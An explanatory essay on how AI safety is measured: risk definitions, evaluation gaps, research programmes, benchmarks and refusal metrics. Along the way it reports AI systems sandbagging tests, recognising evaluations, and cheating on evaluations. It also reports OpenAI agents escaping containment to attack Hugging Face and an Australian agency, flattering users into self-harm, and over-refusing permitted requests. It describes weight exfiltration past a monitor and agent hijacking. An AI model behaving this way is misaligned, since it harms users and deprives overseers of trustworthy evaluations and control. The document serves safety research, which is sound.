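# Measuring AI safety: research programmes, metrics and risk assessment

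## What it means to measure AI safety

An AI system is safe to the extent that it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the research by over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines safety in roughly this way. The systems in question are general-purpose ones, such as the models behind chatbots and coding assistants, which handle many kinds of task. Safety is a matter of degree, so anyone making decisions about such a system needs to know how likely harm is and how bad it would be.

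Measuring AI safety relies on three tools. Research programmes tackle unsolved technical problems, such as how to tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming in a test. Metrics assign a number to a property of a system. Formal risk assessment combines such numbers with other evidence to estimate how likely harm is and how large it would be. People then use this estimate to decide whether to release, restrict or shelve the system.

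### Why testing the model is not enough

Many tests examine a model by itself, but much of its safety depends on who uses it, which safeguards surround it and where its output goes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI safety is not a model property*, using the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. In a small test, they found that language models write persuasive phishing emails, tailored to the recipient using public information. But the text is that of an ordinary email about, say, an urgent deadline, and the malicious content is in the linked web page or the attachment, which the model has no access to. To avoid writing any phishing emails, a model would therefore have to refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the question of whether a model is safe only makes sense in a specified context, and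 that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, such as in email scanners.

They allow exceptions. Sexual abuse imagery of children is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so it makes sense to train the model to refuse to produce it. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, goes further and argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that choosing between them takes judgement in each case. That seems right about safeguards, but it doesn't change the point about measurement, because a refusal rate describes only the model, and whether refusals prevent any harm depends on what users do after being refused.

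Safety engineers in older fields routinely start from the context in which a system will be used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which engineers assess for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. Work on the most advanced AI models typically deals with dangers that are not tied to one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly distinguishes between evaluating a model's outputs to judge whether it is capable and evaluating its effect on what people do to judge whether it is useful to them.

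### The basic terms

A guard dog illustrates the basic terms. The dog is a *hazard*, a source of possible harm. The *harm* is the postman's injured hand. *Risk* combines the possible harm with its likelihood. *Capability* is what the dog can do when someone makes it try. To test this, a trainer puts on a padded sleeve, gives the command and measures the bite. *Propensity* is what the dog tends to do when it has the choice. The sleeve test doesn't measure this, so the trainer has to watch the dog for some weeks while strangers walk past and nobody gives commands. A *safeguard* is anything that makes the harm less likely or smaller, such as a fence or a muzzle.

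Safeguards can reduce the risk from a hazard without changing the hazard itself. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives the example of crossing the ocean, which is very risky in a rowboat and not very risky in a liner. The paper expresses risk symbolically as hazard divided by safeguards. On this view, more safeguards can make the risk as small as one likes, but never zero. The paper also counts awareness as a safeguard, since a hole in the road is less dangerous to a driver who knows about it.

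In AI the hazard is often a dangerous capability, such as skill at finding security flaws in software. Evaluators measure capability by pushing the model to do its best, and propensity to misbehave by giving it the opportunity. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82* describes a benchmark, released in autumn 2026, that measures how often models cheat on various tasks. Safeguards include filters on requests and checks on who gets access.

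Capability, propensity and weak safeguards combined in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped their containment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a UN scientific panel that examined the incident, attributed it to a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal and an environment that allowed it, according to ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026). The agents started out in a supposedly secure internal environment (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #79*, 2026), so a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it.

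### Risk as a list of scenarios

The engineering definition of risk also comes from Kaplan and Garrick. A risk analysis, they wrote, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each possible course of events then yields a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk *R* is the whole set:

*R* = {(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*)}, *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

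For the guard dog, with invented figures and at most one incident a year, the set might look like this:

| Scenario | Probability in a year | Cost | Probability of at least this cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nip that needs a plaster | 0.2 | €20 | 0.2205 |
| Bite that needs stitches | 0.02 | €2,000 | 0.0205 |
| Mauling that needs surgery | 0.0005 | €200,000 | 0.0005 |

The last column adds up the probabilities from the bottom row. Plotted against cost, it gives what Kaplan and Garrick call the risk curve.

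Engineers often use a shorter definition, probability times consequence, which TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* sets beside this one. For the dog, that comes to €4 + €40 + €100 = €144 a year. A terrier that nips seven people a year at €20 each comes to €140, nearly the same, though its bites are minor and the first dog could maul someone. Kaplan and Garrick object that the product equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. The total also hides how much each scenario contributes. Most of the €144 comes from a mauling with a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening each year. The owner has almost no data for estimating that probability, and doubling it would add another €100.

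Nobody can count how often an unreleased AI model has caused a disaster, so its assessors cannot rely on observed frequencies. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, which is the result of repeated trials, from probability, which is a degree of belief. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident of it as of drawing a number no higher than 632 from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Risk in this sense depends on what the assessor knows. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who would have said it was safe to reach into his mailbox, because he did not know that someone had put a rattlesnake in it.

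Critics can always object that the list of scenarios is incomplete, as they did with a well-known study of reactor safety. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding a category for everything the analysts had not thought of and assigning it a probability, starting from the evidence that nothing in it had happened so far. That evidence is stronger when the record is longer, so it counts for a good deal with a reactor design that has run for decades but for little with an AI model that is a few weeks old.

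### What a model adds to cybercrime

Marginal risk, as Bengio and colleagues use the term, is the risk that releasing a model would add. To estimate it for cybercrime, an evaluator would compare two lists of scenarios, one for a world with the model and one for a world without it. The list without the model gives the baseline risk, which is far from zero because criminals already have other models and ordinary hacking tools.

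There is little doubt that AI-aided cyberattacks are a hazard. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers are using general-purpose AI. Underground markets sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release carried by AAP.

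None of this shows how large the difference is. Defenders can use the same skill to find and fix the flaws first, and Bengio and colleagues leave open which side will gain more. The answer also depends on the release condition, meaning whether the developer keeps the model in-house, offers it to vetted customers, lets the public use it or publishes the model itself for download.

Safety assessments also go out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor judged that an earlier generation of openly downloadable models added little cybersecurity risk through automated vulnerability detection. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 the US government asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyber capabilities.

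### From research to decision

*Our Research Agenda*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in November 2023, describes how the institute uses risk scenarios to design tests of AI models. Its researchers work with the National Cyber Security Centre and other partners to find scenarios in which AI-driven attacks could do significant harm. They then work out which abilities a model would need in each scenario and build tests for those abilities. The agenda mentions more than 80 automated tests, with tasks that rise in difficulty to about the level of a cybersecurity expert.

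The scores on those tests are metrics, not probabilities or sums of money, so the institute also develops frameworks for translating them into terms that a risk assessment can use. Assessors do this with a risk model, which describes the steps from hazard to harm and gives an estimate for each. They can then compare the result with a threshold, which is a level of ability or risk at which a developer or government has said it will act.

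Test results also shape further research. The institute found that its quick automated tests often failed to bring out a model's full abilities, so they were a poor guide to what a sophisticated attacker could do with it. In response, its staff designed a method in which teams of cyber and AI specialists probe the model directly.

The institute uses a simpler measure for propensity. Its staff and their government partners wrote requests for technical help with crimes, some openly harmful and some that also had innocent uses. They reworded these to make a large set and gave them to various models. Another language model graded each response as a substantial answer, an unsubstantial answer or a refusal. A high share of substantial answers suggests that a model readily complies. The measure covers only single text exchanges, and it records whether the model complied, not whether its answer would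 have helped a criminal.

Assessors draw on four main kinds of evidence:

- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare one system with another.
- In red-teaming, people or automated systems play the adversary and search for weaknesses and ways to misuse the system.
- A trial with human users, or uplift study, compares how well people do a task with the model and without it.
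- An incident record documents harm that has already happened, such as a rogue OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government agency in June 2026, which the country's prime minister made public that September.

Tests and trials can only measure proxies for harm. CSET points out that nobody carries out a biological attack to see whether a model helps, so evaluators measure an intermediate outcome, such as the time it takes to write a plan. Incidents involve actual harm, but Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe most AI-related harms are.

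Decisions can follow assessments quickly. At the request of the US government, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to what it called trusted partners, to allow time for assessments of the model's capabilities. It released the model to the public on July 9, 2026.

### Who does the measuring

Developers know the most about their own models, including what went into the training data and which safety problems came up during development, and they keep much of this private. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. But developers have mixed motives when they test their own models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if a company's staff build the best hacking system they can around its model, they may find that it works and that they cannot prevent such use. The company would then be knowingly releasing a model that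 attackers can use, and would have been better off not looking. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore have third parties lead the red-teaming.

Independent evaluators have less to lose from unfavourable results, but they often get only limited access to the models. Government institutes can draw on security agencies for knowledge of real attackers, but much of their work is unpublished. The AI Security Institute withholds part of its methods as too sensitive, and the White House decided in 2026 not to publish its framework for evaluating the most advanced models, as Hiscott and colleagues report. Developers could also test one another's models. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to do this earlier in 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety.

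### The evaluation gap

Pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice, no matter who runs them. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap and attribute it to three limits of testing.

Many benchmarks lack construct validity, meaning that they do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. On multiple-choice questions, for instance, a model can often reach the right answer by a shortcut and score higher than its ability warrants.

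Even a sound benchmark score may not predict how a model behaves in real use. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models further to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

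Testers also cannot foresee everything that users will try. Researchers have got past a model's safety training simply by rephrasing a harmful request.

These errors can distort results in either direction. Shortcuts make a model look more able than it is, while sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability in a test, makes it look less able. Researchers have observed sandbagging in experiments. Models have also become more likely to recognise that they are in a test and behave differently there, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Assessors therefore cannot correct for these errors just by marking results down. A strong score on hacking tasks may exaggerate what a criminal could achieve against a working company network, and a weak one may come from a model that was sandbagging. A red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, since red teams often miss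 flaws, particularly when they have little access or few resources.

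## Setting up a research programme around a technical problem

Several of the testing problems described so far have no agreed solution. For instance, nobody can yet tell reliably whether a model is sandbagging, or how well a benchmark score predicts behaviour in real use. Institutes and funders try to turn such problems into research programmes. They state a technical problem, decide which result would count as progress and build a test for it. Then they pay several teams to try different approaches and compare the results on data that none of the teams has seen.

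### From a worry to a test

The worry that AI will make cybercrime worse is too vague to be a research problem yet, because it doesn't specify a model or a group of criminals, and no single observation would settle it. The AI Security Institute has narrowed it by planning uplift studies in which people with little hacking skill attempt a range of tasks, some using an AI model and others using only the internet.

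Trials like these take time, and developers release new models every few weeks. A research programme could therefore check whether a quick automated test can predict the uplift that a trial would find.

Suppose a funder wants a test that predicts how much a model raises the share of people who complete a set of tasks (all the figures here are invented). The funder has trial results for twelve models and gives three teams the results for eight of them. Across those eight, the share rose by 13 percentage points on average. Before the teams start work, the funder announces that a test succeeds if its predictions for the other four models are off by no more than 5 points on average. Team A scores models on several hundred small exercises, team B has each model guide a simulated novice, and team C asks specialists to rate each model's advice. For comparison, the funder adds a baseline that predicts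 13 points for every model.

| Method | Average error on the eight models the teams saw | Average error on the four withheld models |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 2 | 13 |
| Team B | 5 | 6 |
| Team C | 6 | 7 |
| Same guess for every model | 7 | 8 |

Team A seemed far ahead until the funder opened the withheld results, which showed that Team A's test is worse than no test on new models. The team had hundreds of exercises and only eight models, so it could always find a weighting of the exercises that fitted those eight, even if the weighting was meaningless. Team B did best but missed the 5-point target, so the funder should keep running trials. B's lead over C is a single point on four models, too little to justify dropping C.

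The choice of withheld models matters as much as their number. If they are minor updates of models the teams have already seen, even team A's test may do well on them. The funder wants a test for future models, so it should withhold the newest ones, including some from developers outside the eight. It can use them only once, because the teams will adjust their tests to the results once they know them. Other signs of trouble are that the funder loosens the target after seeing the scores, or that errors keep shrinking on familiar models but not on new ones.

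Some worries have to be broken down further before anyone can test them. One is that an AI system might copy itself across the internet beyond anyone's control. Staff at the AI Security Institute identified the abilities the system would need, divided those into smaller ones, and built a benchmark of 50 tasks to test them, often with simulated websites and networks. In one task, the system has to smuggle out a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, while doing a legitimate job, without a second model noticing. Testing the abilities separately shows which ones a system still lacks. However, a system that found a route the list doesn't cover would score low and still be dangerous.

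### Which problems researchers put on the list

The Singapore Consensus is an attempt to agree on which problems deserve such programmes. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, wrote up the first edition after a conference in April 2025 with participants from 11 countries. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, led the writing of an update after a second meeting in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Both editions begin with a chapter on risk assessment, and its headings changed in a year:

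| Heading in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Audit techniques and benchmarks | Part of a new heading, "System Evaluations" |
| Dangerous capability and propensity assessment | Part of "System Evaluations" |
| Metrology for AI risk assessment | No heading of its own |
| Downstream impact assessment and forecasting | Kept, with risk analysis added |
| System safety assessment | Kept |
| Secure evaluation infrastructure | Kept |
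| Loss-of-control risk assessment | Kept |

In 2025, Tegmark and colleagues complained that AI tests generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. They argued that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins, such as a limit set well below the level people fear because the test might be inaccurate. Part of this argument remains in the 2026 edition as a call for better documented and more reproducible benchmarks. The earlier edition also discussed how far insurers' methods of pricing risk could work for AI, and warned that these methods miss harms that are hard to express in money or that come from several risks interacting. The new chapter has no obvious place for that problem.

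Casper and Mindermann devote a passage to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They cite tests of Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. The model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo concluded the results could not provide reliable evidence of alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The research Casper and Mindermann want includes removing the cues that reveal a test and watching for suspicious behaviour during testing.

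The other addition is worst-case risk. The worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model can do, so most assessments underestimate this risk. Some researchers try to narrow the gap by testing versions of a model without its trained refusals, giving it tools, or slightly altering its weights. According to Casper and Mindermann, no established method can give high confidence about the worst case.

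The 2025 chapter's discussion of loss of control focused on how much experts disagree about its likelihood. The 2026 chapter draws on more experiments, including tests of whether models can replicate themselves or resist being shut down. Casper and Mindermann treat these as early evidence about individual abilities, since none shows that a current system could escape control altogether.

The updated chapter also treats cybercrime as more urgent. Some developers now report that their tests no longer rule out a "high" level of risk, at which a model could automate whole attacks or find and exploit flaws that matter in practice. The resulting research priorities are to understand better how attackers would use AI, design harder tests of hacking ability, and build tools that help defenders find and patch flaws faster.

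Outside the risk chapter, the biggest change is that societal resilience, meaning preparation for harm that prevention fails to stop, went from a subsection on control to one of the report's four main areas. Casper and Mindermann attribute this to the growth in misuse and malfunctions. They also think existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. For sexual abuse imagery of children, for example, they consider the science fairly mature and think the bottleneck is setting common standards and getting companies to adopt them. A funder should first check whether developers already have a working method that they don't use, because in that case another research programme will not help much.

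### Two government agendas

The American counterpart of the AI Security Institute has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the change as pro-innovation and pro-science. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). By mid-October the centre was called CAISSI, and its full name is the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

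Under its earlier name, the centre published a list of open questions almost entirely about metrology, the topic that lost its heading in Singapore. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman begin with construct validity. They then ask whether a result applies in other settings, how to determine how much of a benchmark was in a model's training data, and when one AI system can reliably grade another.

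A second group of questions concerns what people may conclude from a score. For example, many evaluations lack a human baseline. An AI agent that solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks sounds less alarming if first-year students solve 80%. Evaluators also need ways to combine conflicting test results and to state the uncertainty that many reports leave out.

The remaining questions are about measurement after release. Keller and colleagues ask how to measure a safeguard's causal effect on real-world outcomes. For cybercrime, that would mean finding out whether a filter on hacking requests reduces successful attacks or only sends attackers to another model. This is probably the most useful question on the list, and one of the hardest, because people who misuse models hide what they do.

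The AI Security Institute organises its agenda by type of harm. It picks risks that could be severe and widespread or threaten national security, that advanced AI makes worse, and that a government body is well placed to work on. For each domain it publishes a problem statement, its current methods and future objectives. In cybersecurity, it wants to find out which abilities are the bottlenecks for attackers, test agents on whole sequences of steps in simulated company networks, and compare the difficulty of its tasks with human performance. In its work on criminal misuse, the next step is to set longer tasks, have specialists write the marking scheme, and compare the results with what people can do using internet search.

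Work on a technical problem, such as how to state uncertainty, can produce a method that is useful in every domain, but its developers may never learn whether it improved a decision about a real model. Staff on a programme about a single domain, such as cybercrime, have users waiting for their results but may duplicate another team's work on the same measurement problem in biology. The British institute tries to cover both approaches and has a separate group working on the science of evaluation across domains.

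CAISI also worked on particular threats, such as agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or message that an AI agent will read, and the agent carries them out. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) describes how the centre's staff built a copy of an office software suite and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files. They found that security benchmarks often overstate how well models resist attacks, because the attacks in a benchmark are fixed, while real attackers adapt. So they built a system that searches for better attacks and records how much effort it takes to break each model. This measure is more useful to defenders than a pass rate, because a model that withstands a hundred old attacks may still fail against a new one.

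### Blind tests at NIST

Comparing approaches on withheld data requires keeping that data secret, which is hard when models learn from much of the public internet. NIST set up the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) as a neutral host. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), data providers submit a dataset that nobody else can access, with a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST runs on the data in a closed environment. Data providers learn how leading models perform on their own problem without having to run an evaluation, and model providers learn how their models compare with others on the same data.

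NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the three opening tests, all of which combine images and text:

| Task | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny devices that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

Mean squared error is the average of the squared gaps between the model's answers and the right ones, so one large mistake can count for more than several small ones. A detection cost function is a weighted sum of missed events and false alarms. In fire detection, for example, its designers have to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed fire, and different weights could change which model scores best.

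AITE's design would also suit safety tests, although none of the three tasks measures how dangerous a model is. For example, a bank could supply fraud attempts from its own records and find out which models detect them. NIST intends AITE to handle sensitive but unclassified data of this kind and to grow through four phases to hundreds of tests.

AITE is still at an early stage. It launched in July 2026 with results from one example model, and the evaluation period began in August, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. The public leaderboard is to show a measure of uncertainty beside each score. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting a model to do similarly well on new data and tasks, at least while there are so few tests.

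Keeping test data secret prevents models from seeing the answers in advance, but it doesn't make the task a good proxy for the property people care about. Secrecy also becomes less effective with repeated testing, because a developer who can submit many versions and keep whichever scores best will gradually fit the hidden data without ever seeing it.

### Public money for several approaches

Two British programmes allocate public money differently. The Alignment Project, a fund led by the AI Security Institute, started in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. It invited proposals from many fields, including complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) planned its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme around the single idea that an AI system should come with a mathematical proof that it will stay within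 stated limits, given a model of its surroundings.

A fund that supports many approaches loses less if one fails, but it has trouble comparing their results. A theorem and a psychology experiment can't be scored on the same scale, so the funder has to rely on expert judgement or require each team to name in advance a result that would show its approach had failed. A programme built on one idea, such as formal proof, can set clearer milestones because a computer can check whether a proof is valid. However, the proof applies only to the modelled surroundings, so a valid proof about a simplified power grid guarantees nothing about a fault that the model leaves out.

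### When AI systems do the research

A funder can also try more approaches by having AI systems do some of the research. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested this in a study published in August 2026. Their automated researchers reduced all ten model failures the study targeted, while work by 28 human researchers covered seven.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, so the count of ten to seven is not clear evidence of a win. The lack of human results for the other three failures is reason enough for caution. A direct comparison would give people and machines the same failures, the same time and computing budget, and the same withheld cases. It would also measure how far each side reduced a failure and whether the fix made the model worse at something else.

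Withheld data matters more when research is automated, because a system that can run thousands of experiments against a score will find whatever raises it, including flaws in the scoring. CAISI has published research on AI agents that try to cheat on standard evaluations, and there is little reason to expect an agent searching for a safety method to behave differently. The organisers should keep the final test out of the agent's reach and have people examine the winning method before anyone relies on it.

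### How to judge a programme

Money, staff and papers are inputs, and a programme can have plenty of all three without finding anything out. NIST's AI Safety Consortium started in 2024 with about 200 partners and grew to about 280 members, but the agency had shared no records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Without such records, outsiders can't tell whether the growing consortium has done good work.

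A better sign is that people outside the programme can get its method to work. CAISI released the improved code for its hijacking tests, so other laboratories can try to reproduce the results. The method should then work on cases that were not used to develop it, which is where team A failed.

The most demanding criterion is that a result changes a decision. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests missed that its model GPT-4o had become excessively flattering, and the model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. A reliable test would have been immediately useful, because the company could have held the model back. A more precise hacking score is much less useful if the developer would release the model on the same terms whatever the score.

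Good research can also fail to reach decision-makers. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as a reason to bring CAISSI's leadership closer to the administration's decisions on AI, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A funder can reduce this risk by asking at the start who will use the result and what they would do differently.

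By these standards, the field as a whole has moved slowly. Both editions of the Singapore Consensus state, in the same words, that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. The writers may just have carried the sentence over, but more than 100 contributors could have objected to it.

These criteria, like most incentives in research, favour problems that are easy to score. A team with a benchmark can show measurable progress within months, while a team studying whether a company's managers act on warnings may have none to show for years. Casper and Mindermann describe tests of model capabilities as almost ubiquitous and audits of how organisations handle safety as uncommon, and they think researchers greatly neglect AI's effects on society. A supposed safety score can also improve merely because it tracks a model's general ability.

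Defenders of scored problems reply, with some justification, that a score at least shows failure. Without the withheld results, team A's funder would have adopted a useless test, and nobody can say whether the NIST consortium failed, because it published no goal that it could fail to meet. A test that breaks a safeguard proves that it can be broken, but scores are weaker evidence of success because a safeguard that holds has only withstood the attacks that somebody tried.

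Funders can bring some of this discipline to problems that have no ready score by asking for dated predictions. Casper and Mindermann cite an analysis of posts on a ChatGPT discussion forum, where talk of emotional dependence on the chatbot rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press covered it. The researchers did this analysis in hindsight, knowing when the coverage had come. A programme could run the same analysis on current posts, publish its warnings as they arise, and count after two years how many came true and how many harms it missed.

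## Defining the safety property and building a metric for it

A funder comparing safety methods and a company deciding whether to release a model both need a number that tracks the property they care about. To build one, researchers name the property, say what behaviour would show it, choose tasks, write a scoring rule, check the scorer against experts, and state what the number does not measure. A mistake at any step still produces a number that looks as precise as a good one.

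In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published advice on this work, *Building strong safety evaluations*. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of whether a model's responses make harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. In the terms used so far, such an evaluation measures propensity rather than capability. The company concedes that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

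### From a property to a score

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) built a small benchmark that goes through all the steps. It tests how chatbots reply to American teenagers with mental-health problems.

"Safe for teenagers" would be too vague to test, so the researchers narrowed the property to how competently a chatbot responds when a teenager reveals a problem such as self-injury. They kept to one country and age group because the risks differ between populations. They rated the chatbot's replies on an existing scale with five dimensions. One is alliance building, on which a reply scores badly if it lacks empathy or misses the teenager's concern.

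Anthropic recommends deciding before testing starts what question to answer and whether it is observational or causal, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. An observational test describes how a model behaves, while a causal test shows whether a particular change affected that behaviour. If a company ships a new model together with a new filter and the failure rate falls from 5% to 3%, it can't tell which of them helped. To find out, it would have to run the same model with and without the filter.

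Some prompts in the teenage benchmark state the problem outright, while others only hint at it, wrap it in a role-play or reveal it over several messages. This variety matters because models handle the obvious cases best. In August 2026, Transluce, a research group that tests AI systems, published results from over 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide, a weakness that a benchmark of plain statements would have missed.

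Yu and colleagues' scoring rule combines the quality of the reply with the severity of the problem. The four severity levels come from a clinical scale, and experts assigned them weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. A poor reply to a problem at the top level therefore counts ten times as much as an equally poor reply two levels down.

Readers easily overlook some of the decisions in scoring rules, such as how to count refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions and ranked second. When the testers counted its refusals as failures, it scored 56% and ranked 94th. The higher score is a better guide to what the model knows, while the lower one better indicates how useful it would be in a chemistry lab.

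Evaluators also have to decide whether to score single replies or whole conversations. Business Standard reports that Anthropic fails a model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point in a simulated conversation. Under this rule, a model with a 2% chance of a bad reply at each turn, independent of the other turns, would fail about 18% of ten-turn conversations. It would then look far more dangerous than a model that scored 2% on single questions, even though both gave bad replies at the same rate.

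### Checking the scorer

An AI model usually grades the transcripts, because people can't read tens of thousands of them. In the teenage benchmark, the AI grader agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items. With so few items, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to nearly 90%. The two disagreed mainly when the expert inferred a meaning that the conversation did not spell out, which is a serious weakness in a benchmark that relies partly on hints.

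Anthropic warns that graders may also overlook harmful information, favour longer answers or prefer models from their own developer. A grader can also pass a harmful reply because the reply includes a warning. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific misuse across 12 disciplines, reports that existing AI graders lack scientific expertise and rely on surface wording. It therefore scores harm in parts and has the grader retrieve relevant material first. In its developers' own comparison, this method agreed with experts more closely than other methods did.

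Anthropic advises builders to report how well the grader agrees with experts, to consider grading with a different model from the ones under test, and to read a sample of transcripts by hand. Builders should also report what share of the harmful replies the grader caught, because a high agreement rate can hide missed harms. If 5 replies in 100 are harmful, a grader that passes everything will agree with the experts on 95 of them and miss every harmful one.

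The last step is to state what the score leaves out. Yu and colleagues explain that their score does not estimate the likelihood of harm, the number of teenagers harmed or their clinical outcomes. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests reading safety tests as scientists read papers, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims those measurements support.

### Why refusals are a poor measure of safety

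Many safety tests count refusals, which are easy to recognise. But a refusal rate often lacks construct validity, because refusing is not the same as preventing harm. Anthropic gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm. It would score very well but fail a person who needed a sympathetic reply and directions to human help.

Suppose 100 people write to each of two chatbots about self-harm, and 10 of them ask about methods (the figures are invented). Chatbot A refuses to talk to anyone. Chatbot B withholds the methods but talks to all 100 people and tells them where to find help. A looks far safer if the metric is refusal rate (100% versus 10%), but B scores 100% and A scores 0% if the metric is the share of people who got an appropriate reply.

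Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic's remedy is to measure two errors, complying with harmful requests and rejecting harmless ones. A model can avoid the first error by refusing everything or the second by answering everything, but neither approach avoids both. In cybersecurity, a good model would decline to give instructions for an attack but still explain how a company can protect itself. Anthropic wants subject specialists to help design the tests because someone has to decide which requests count as harmful.

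Requests with both good and bad uses are the hardest to sort. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a benchmark for such requests that the data company Scale AI developed with the US government's testing centre. Experts curated its 600 chemistry questions, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. The roughly 30 advanced models Scale tested typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%.

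The models also classified each question as dual-use or not, meaning whether the answer could serve good or bad purposes. Their assessments of severity often differed from the experts', and they answered most of the questions they had flagged. A benchmark that only tested whether models could spot risky questions would therefore have been a poor guide to how they respond to those questions.

Answering a flagged question can be reasonable, since a question about making a protein may come from a student. More worryingly, the models' willingness to answer did not depend on the balance of risk and benefit. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but they didn't find them.

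Scale also describes DualChem as a way to study uplift for novices. That claim needs further evidence, because a correct answer from a model doesn't show that a novice could use it or couldn't have found it elsewhere.

For cybercrime, *CyberDualEval* (2026) replaces the count of refusals with a measure closer to harm. The benchmark has 430 tasks based on software vulnerabilities, each with three phases, from analysing the flaw to exploiting it, for a total of 1,290 phases. Its score estimates how much a response reduces an attacker's remaining effort, so a short reply that solves the hard part might score higher than a long one full of general background. For a subset of tasks, the researchers built working software environments to check whether the model's answer was technically correct. They found that current models do not distinguish well enough between low-risk and high-risk requests.

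A carefully scored test can still cover too little of the path to harm. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says that the labs' existing tests arguably leave out physical obstacles to making a biological weapon, which are central to the sceptics' case. Epoch AI concluded that the tests showed that the risk was plausible, but were not strong evidence that a model could enable an amateur to make such a weapon. It still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding precautions, so a test may be good enough to support a cautious decision but too weak to establish that the danger is real.

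### What 210 benchmarks measure

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks to see how common such problems are. They sorted them by how well people understood the risks being tested:

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Known risks with set triggers, such as a fixed list of prompts for getting past safeguards | 170 |
| Anticipated risks whose particular forms the test has to find | 33 |
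| Problems well documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treated as safety risks | 5 |
| Risks that nobody had foreseen | 2 |

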